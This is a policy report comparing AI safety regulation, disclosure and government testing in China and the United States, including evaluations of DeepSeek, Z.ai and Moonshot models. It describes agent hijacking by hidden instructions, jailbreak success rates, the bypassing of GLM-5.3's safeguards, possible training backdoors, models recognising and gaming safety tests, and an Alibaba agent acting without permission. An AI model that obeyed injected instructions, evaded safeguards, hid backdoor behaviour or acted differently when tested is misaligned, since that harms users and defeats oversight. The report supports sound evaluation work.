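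In a related defence, Chinese industry insiders told the *South China Morning Post* in February 2026 that their firms were reducing AI's risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them through a Western lens. The Star's reprint, *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, adds that developers stressed cultural context. This is a reasonable objection to rankings that treat a missing English-language document as proof of missing work, because a Chinese company may report to its regulator what an American one would put in a system card. It also applies to content, since countries legitimately disagree about what a chatbot should say. It is much less persuasive about pathogens or attacks on power grids, which do the same damage everywhere. A company could answer the criticism on those subjects by showing its own method and results, in Chinese and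 by its own standards.

### Who falls outside

The regime applies to developers through the services they offer in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no services there, so they file nothing with the CAC, and neither has signed the alliance's pledge. Regulators can block a foreign service that breaks the rules, but this would not protect a Chinese power station from an attacker using an American model in another country. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. The Chinese system gives his ministry no way to examine either model before release.

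CAICT or any Chinese company can download and test American open-weight models, but few public products in China use them. TC260's 2024 document told providers that build on another company's model to choose one that its developer had already filed. An American developer with no public service in China has no reason to file, so a Chinese start-up that wants to launch a chatbot will usually build on Qwen or DeepSeek. Chinese officials therefore collect the most paperwork on Chinese models, whose developers they could most easily question without it.

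## What developers inside and outside the regimes publish

A hospital or power company choosing an AI model cannot read filings in Beijing or classified scores in Washington, so it depends on what developers and outside testers publish. The largest American laboratories publish far more than anyone else. Among other developers, nationality is a weaker guide to how much they publish.

### Ten developers compared

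The table uses evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected for its AI Safety Index up to 3 June 2026, and adds some later events. The index does not include Moonshot.

| Developer | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability results at launch | Outside testers | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, the most detailed | Yes | CAISI and UK AISI; no independent audit | Has disclosed its own incidents |
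| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, the broadest range | CAISI, METR and others | Has disclosed its own incidents; regular reports on misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, in less detail | CAISI agreement; pays some outside testers | Framework has a clause on notifying government |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, but none on manipulation | Some; pays people who report flaws | Has disclosed an incident |
| xAI | Yes, but no defined decision-maker | Some; none on AI research | CAISI agreement | Signed the EU code's safety chapter |
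| Mistral | No | Little or nothing | No evidence in the index summary | Signed the EU code |
| Z.ai | No | Little or nothing | CAISI and UK AISI, after release | Legal duty to tell Chinese authorities |
| DeepSeek | No | Little or nothing | UK AISI, after release; CAICT | Legal duty to tell Chinese authorities |
| Alibaba | No | Little or nothing | CAICT, mostly without naming the models | Legal duty to tell Chinese authorities |
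| Moonshot | None known | A hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI had to wait for Kimi K3's weights | Legal duty to tell Chinese authorities |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most information. They document how they tested their models, and they run some tests on "helpful-only" versions, which comply with requests that the public versions would refuse. One reviewer for the index also praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model works against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

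Even these results can be hard to act on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic reported scores on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, although its framework set no formal threshold for hacking. Readers could see the model's scores but not what score would have changed the company's plans. No company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the 2026 index. In these trials, two groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with the model's help and one without. Without that comparison, readers have to guess from benchmark scores how much a model would help a novice.

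The group of companies that publish serious tests has grown slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests of whether their models could help cause large-scale harm such as biological or cyber terrorism. A year later, Meta had done more testing, and xAI had published some results, which one reviewer thought had "gaping holes". Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index still gave reviewers little to assess. Moonshot's hacking score came later, in October, when TNW reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data.

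### What outside testers may publish

An outside test helps the public only if the tester can report what it found. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms in late 2025. Testers who examined the public version of a model after release could publish without the company's approval. Results from before release fell under confidentiality agreements that let the company review and redact the text before publication. OpenAI also had the final say on which outside test results its system cards included. METR did publish a full report under these arrangements, but the terms are strictest for tests done early enough to affect a release.

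Payment is another concern. Reviewers for the 2026 index noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Good testing is expensive, and a paid tester can still be honest, but readers need to know the terms to judge the result. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish.

Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It acknowledged that the tests finished after a period of broad internal use. Any risk to or from the company's own systems would therefore have begun before testing was complete.

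Testers of open-weight models can publish their results without permission. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 using its own tests and Z.ai's reported results. The public can therefore read an American government assessment of a Chinese model whose developer has no agreement with CAISI, while most of what CAISI learns about unreleased American models stays private.

### Who learns about an incident

Companies in both countries have promised or are required to tell their own governments about dangers, but different events trigger the reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Chinese rules require a provider of generative AI that finds illegal content or misuse to stop the generation, fix the problem and promptly inform the authorities. Providers of deepfake services have a similar duty. These rules suit a chatbot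 that produces banned material, but they may not cover an unreleased model that broke out of a test environment, since the public would not have been using it.

The American promises concerned models' capabilities. In mid-2025 Anthropic's framework committed it to notifying the US government if a model needed protection above the framework's second level. Google DeepMind's framework had a clause about models that reached a "Critical Capability Level". Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and the 2026 index still urges OpenAI to promise to notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Developers covered by EU or Californian law must also report serious incidents to officials there.

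The public learns of AI incidents mainly from companies that choose to disclose them. OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted and, like Anthropic and Meta, has disclosed breaches by its models during testing. The index also records an incident at Alibaba in which an AI agent acted without permission, so incidents at Chinese companies do sometimes become public. Reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. Because disclosure is largely voluntary, a raw count of known incidents would make companies look more dangerous the more they disclose.

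### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, measured disclosure across much of the Chinese industry. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' coverage, gives the main results:

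| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases in the first row include the nine in the second. For the other 22, people could use the model before they could read the result.

A result counted only if it came from a safety evaluation and matched a particular model, so a company's general account of its safety work would not be enough. The 13 releases counted in neither the 31 nor the 813 probably had some safety disclosure but no test result that researchers could match to the model. Safety evaluations can include tests of whether a chatbot produces offensive content, so the share of releases with published dangerous-capability results may be even lower.

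The total of 857 exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it averages about 95 releases per company, far more than any of them has had flagship models. Developers often release one model in several sizes, then add versions for coding, mathematics or images. The smaller versions can count as undisclosed even if the company tests the largest one thoroughly and publishes the result. Some of these gaps matter little, because a tiny model that runs on a phone is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but others matter more because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese practice has improved.

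SemiAnalysis found results for 20 of 317 releases from five start-ups, about 6 percent, and for 11 of 540 releases from four technology giants, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, about 2 percent. The start-ups' rate was three times as high, but the difference per company was smaller. Each start-up published results for an average of four releases, compared with just under three for each giant. Much of the difference in rates comes from how many models the giants release.

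A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. SemiAnalysis accepts this possibility, and Chinese rules require companies to give test results to regulators but not to publish them.

Concordia AI's figure looks much better, as five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with at least one release in a year. Both figures can be right, because Concordia counted developers and SemiAnalysis counted releases. Suppose ten companies each release 20 models in a year, and five publish a safety result for one model each. Half of the developers have disclosed something, but only 2.5 percent of the releases come with a result. Concordia's figure also covers a single recent year, while SemiAnalysis included years when hardly anyone disclosed. Concordia's is better evidence of whether Chinese developers are willing to publish at all, but a customer looking up a given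 model will find something closer to SemiAnalysis's figure.

Neither figure shows whether the tests were good. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025) explains that developers' self-assessments follow no common standard and lack independent checks. Concordia AI therefore runs its own tests on models from 15 developers worldwide, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

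SemiAnalysis's study has no matching count for American companies, so 3.6 percent cannot show how much worse Chinese disclosure is. An American count under the same rules would have to include every small model in families such as Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron, and would probably also produce a low percentage. Two other findings suggest that weak disclosure is common in both countries:

- Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, a news summary of Stanford HAI's 2026 index, reports that most frontier laboratories publish capability scores but no comparable results for safety, fairness, security or factuality. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks that Stanford tracked.
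- The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of thirty leading AI agents, built mainly in the United States and China. Developers of just four had published a system card for the agent itself.

The Cambridge finding is about products built on models, and some of the other 26 agents may run on models that have their own system cards. But a model's card may not cover what the model does once a product lets it browse the web or operate a computer.

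### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of practices. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, chosen mainly for the strength of their models in April, and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
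- information sharing

Staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the evidence in the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts graded companies against fixed standards, not against each other, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

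| Developer | Country | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | Yes |
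| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | No |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. Small differences near a boundary mean little. For example, xAI failed with 0.65, while a D- starts at 0.7. The institute also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, although the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed. Since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), Meta's grade has risen and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, which may explain some of the smaller changes.

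The index mainly scores published material. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. A laboratory that tests every model thoroughly and publishes nothing could get the same F for risk assessment as one that tests nothing. The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Their answers may have filled gaps in the public record, or companies that do more safety work may be more willing to describe it. Answering also earned some credit directly, because survey participation is one of the indicators.

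Axios also reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. These views could well make the grades harsher overall, and a company that dismisses such risks, as reviewers said Mistral does, will do badly on existential safety. They explain less about why Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral, since the same panel graded both.

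### How far nationality predicts practice

American companies hold the four highest places in the index. The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the national averages. Three companies received failing grades, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

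The gap between the countries is largest in risk assessment, where grades depend heavily on what companies publish about their tests. All three Chinese companies failed, while the American companies averaged 1.78 grade points. In current harms, which relies more on outside benchmarks and publicly reported incidents, the American average is 1.48 and the Chinese average is 1.37. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher there than Meta and xAI. Nationality therefore predicts what these companies publish much better than how they perform when outsiders provide the evidence.

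This does not mean Chinese models are as safe as American ones. The benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, which China's filing tests also require, and they do not measure whether a model could help with a serious attack. Work for the US military and lawsuits over users' deaths also counted against American companies, and Western reporters and courts may notice fewer problems with a Chinese chatbot used mostly in China.

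The panel's unfamiliarity with China is unlikely to fully explain the Chinese companies' low grades for disclosure. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain, and said that companies there may make few voluntary promises partly because regulators have different expectations. It also said that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, so their grades might have been lower without credit for rules they have to follow.

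Company size is another possible explanation. The OECD (2025) analysed voluntary reports that companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, NTT and Fujitsu had submitted to the G7, and found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced ways of managing risk. That fits Google but not Alibaba, which publishes no safety framework despite having far more resources than most start-ups.

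Joining a voluntary regime is also a poor guide to a developer's score on the index, even though the index gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the European code. Mistral signed both and came last, while Meta refused the European code and came fourth. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

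## DeepSeek and Z.ai: government tests from outside

DeepSeek and Z.ai have no testing agreement with the US government. CAISI downloads their published weights from Hugging Face, installs them on its own cloud servers and runs its own tests. The British and Japanese institutes also test these models without the developers' help, and neither company has to answer questions from any of these testers.

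### DeepSeek in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it started with DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some of its own.

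The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking. The gap was much smaller elsewhere. In scores that CAISI published that December, V3.1 got 40 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench and GPT-5 got 73.5 percent, but their scores were within a point of each other on a broad exam of academic knowledge.

The security findings were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. For example, an AI office assistant might open an email that tells it to forward the user's passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that resisted best, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tested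 jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore apply to businesses that run the model themselves. DeepSeek's service may add filters that block some of these requests.

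### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5.

The two sides had run different benchmarks. DeepSeek's report did not include the first three in this table, which gives the percentage of tasks solved:

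| Benchmark | Can outsiders see the questions? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few third parties may have | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
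| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Three mathematics contests | Yes | 96–97 | 92–95 | 96–100 |

V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks. On the others it was at most five points behind and sometimes ahead. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. Public questions may also have been in the training data, which raises scores without making a model more capable. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

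### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI combined these results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Counting correct answers can mislead when students take different exams, because some questions are harder than others. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. CAISI treated 35 models as the students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as the questions.

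If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. A 200-point gain multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

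A model that solves 20 percent of tasks at some level of difficulty has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A model 200 points stronger has odds of about 0.79 and solves 44 percent of the same tasks, and one 400 points stronger has odds of 2.5 and solves 71 percent. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 78 percent of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves 20 percent.

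The same gain looks much smaller on easy tasks. A model that already solves 95 percent of them would solve 99.5 percent with 400 more points. This is why the mathematics contests barely separate the models, and why a small percentage gap can correspond to a lag of many months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the top Chinese and American models at about 3 percent in October, a record low. That figure is compatible with CAISI's estimate if it comes mainly from benchmarks where every strong model scores near the maximum.

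CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting each model's score against its release date and finding when American models reached the same level. The estimate depends partly on how CAISI weights the tests. For V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to each of five subjects, so the only abstract-reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, counted as much as all three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.2, listed no abstract-reasoning test, so the two models' lags are not strictly comparable.

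Statisticians disagree about how well the method suits AI. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard tools were designed for human exams, which have many students and few questions. CAISI had 35 models, and five of its benchmarks alone contain more than 900 tasks. In work published by NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that an explicit statistical model helps evaluators estimate uncertainty and identify hard questions. Both points are reasonable. The order of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is secure, because the 460-point gap is far larger than the margin of error of about 28 points on each score, but an estimate of the lag to the nearest month is less secure.

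### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its findings on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, agent security or safeguards, so the assessment gave the public information that the developer had not. It was more favourable than the DeepSeek report:

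- **Hijacking.** CAISI chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each scenario, and none ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.
- **Hacking requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even after CAISI applied a public jailbreak. But in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step, it never refused.
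- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows willingness to help and not how useful the help would be.

The first two results mean that an attacker who states a criminal purpose will usually get no help from GLM-5.2, while one who presents the same work as routine engineering may get a great deal. CAISI warned that these figures are a lower bound on misuse, because it used only prompts to try to get past the refusals.

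### The British estimate

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro only on hacking. The main test set had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with at least three years' experience, and eight an expert with ten or more. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

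The second part used simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the testers estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had been out for seven months and was not the best model of its time at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the four to seven months in UK AISI's headline.

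UK AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, and when a model stalls, the testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026, but UK AISI cautioned that this does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made much larger jumps in April.

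Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a non-government estimate close to the British one. It uses an index compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, on which the best open model was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

### Private benchmarks

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench or the agency's hijacking tests and safeguard questions. A developer that thinks its score is wrong cannot look for a faulty question or an unfair scoring rule. Neutral readers also have to trust an American agency on the tests where Chinese models look worst.

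CAISI has a good reason to keep some questions private, since published questions soon turn up in training data. V4 Pro trailed by a similar margin on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and this suggests that the private tests did not give wildly different results from public ones. The CTF result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks on V4 Pro and estimated its results on the rest.

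CAISI could answer most of this criticism by letting a second institute run the private tests and publish the results. CAISI has already assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. A partner outside the American alliance, such as Singapore's institute, would reassure Chinese readers more than UK AISI would.

### The choice of cost comparison

In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, and which achieved similar results to V3.1 for 35 percent less on average. The comparison is useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest model that can do the job, but it gives a poor idea of how DeepSeek's prices compare with American prices in general.

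CAISI explained its choice of comparison model better for V4 Pro. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. This result favoured DeepSeek, which is some evidence that the method was not rigged.

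UK AISI compared V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, the closed model with the most similar hacking record. On tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. This doesn't contradict CAISI's comparison, because CAISI looked for the cheapest American substitute.

The British comparison is more useful for judging risk because it shows what an attacker could afford. A full attempt to attack the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These are estimates based on advertised prices, and UK AISI ran the open models through other providers.

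### Weak elicitation

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes a test that went badly wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings at once: whether the testing software sent past reasoning back to the model, whether it kept the reasoning it received in the model's context, and whether it explicitly requested reasoning mode. On the second run GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34, well above the 5.22 of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and in eight tasks it reached the highest level, control over what the program does next. GLM-5.2 rose only to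 3.37. The institute could not tell which of the three settings had made the difference.

If the testers had stopped after the first run, they would have told Japanese companies that the new model posed almost no risk of this kind of attack. They caught the mistake because the score was implausible, and they would probably have missed it if the score had been 5.

CAISI takes some precautions against unsuitable settings. It uses the settings that developers recommend, and before testing GLM-5.2 it reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two question-and-answer benchmarks. It also adopted Z.ai's wording for mathematics questions; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. But those two benchmarks consist of short questions, and unsuitable settings may hurt performance only in long tasks like the ones in Japan.

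These tests also fail to draw out Chinese models' full abilities, which makes the models look further behind than they are. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but nobody retrained the open models to remove their refusals, as a determined attacker would. GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack-building tasks, however, so removing its refusals might not have changed its results on them much. UK AISI thinks its tests understated open models' abilities only slightly. It makes sense to treat any measured lag as an upper limit and plan for a shorter one.

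### A tester from a rival government

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Software developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "political hit piece" and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware. In September 2026, an introduction to a translated think-tank report on the Chinese site Huxiu argued that American talk of security threats from Chinese AI serves to justify suppressing it.

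CAISI's instructions support some of this suspicion. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Politicians also claim more from its work than the findings support. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the V4 Pro evaluation as a way for businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, although the published evaluation covers ability and cost but no security results.

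The best defence of the measurements is that other people can repeat them. On ExploitBench, which is public, three parties with different interests have reported results. Here they are as a share of the maximum score:

| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 21.0% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% (best of three tries) | 52.1% | about 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% | – |

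The American and Japanese figures for GLM-5.2 are almost identical. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than Z.ai's, partly because CAISI counted the best of three tries, which it would have had no reason to do if it had wanted to belittle Chinese models. An agency can also exaggerate a danger for political purposes, but Z.ai's own figure is close to CAISI's.

The private security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

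Agreement on hacking scores does not settle the dispute about the political tests, because what a chatbot should say about Taiwan is partly a matter of values. A Chinese ministry could devise an equally unflattering test for American models. Neither the V4 Pro evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 assessment tests political narratives, which makes both easier for a foreign reader to accept.

### Facts that only the developer has

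*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, is unusual evidence of what outside testers miss. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected during that training, and that results on benchmarks for building attacks more than doubled. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Staff at Z.ai probably knew by mid-July that CAISI's figures would soon be out of date, but officials in Washington had no way to find out.

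The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A developer could, in principle, train a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular company, and testers who never mentioned that company would see nothing unusual. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. No public test has found such a backdoor in a DeepSeek or Z.ai model, which is mildly reassuring, but tests could also miss a well-hidden one.

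Models can also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that V4 Pro's written reasoning described a scenario as probably fictional. All testers face this problem, but a developer can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in millions of real conversations, whereas CAISI has only the tests.

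Outsiders also cannot measure a developer's intentions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment. The result shows that the safeguards were weak, but not whether Z.ai had tried hard and failed, or whether any test result would have made it keep the weights private.

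## Moonshot's Kimi models: testing around an open release

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, provides better evidence than Z.ai on whether safety testing can change what a Chinese developer releases. In October 2026 it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, and reported how much ability the model lost. Moonshot has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the European code, and the American framework exempts open-weight models, so it was not asked to do this under any of the three.

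Three months earlier, British and American testers had examined the previous model, K3, in the short time between its launch and the release of its weights.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model, and CAISI evaluates it the same month |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 on its own service and promises the weights by 27 July |
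| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI publish a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability |
| Late July 2026 | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro on its own service and promises the weights by 4 November |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights |

### Service first, weights later

CAISI tested K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still trailed the leading American models. Moonshot had already published the weights, so the result came too late to affect the release.

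Moonshot launched K3 eleven days before its deadline for releasing the model's weights. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. They could only send it requests through Moonshot's service, at prices close to those of Anthropic's mid-range models.

Once the public can use a model through Moonshot's own service, outsiders can test it before the weights are released. They can't study it as well as they could with the weights, but Moonshot can still change its mind about the release, which it could not undo later. For an open model whose developer has no testing agreement, this is the closest that outsiders get to pre-release access. Moonshot may have chosen the interval for commercial reasons, since a period of exclusivity brings customers to its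 service, but testers benefit either way.

### The joint assessment of K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the launch. It covers only hacking and relies mainly on two tests.

One was ExploitBench, the public benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Japan's institute later used to test GLM-5.3. It scores models on how far they get through the stages of an attack. A model first has to reach the faulty code and make the program crash. It then tries to use the crash to read and write the program's memory, and after that to control which instruction the program runs next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

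The other was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
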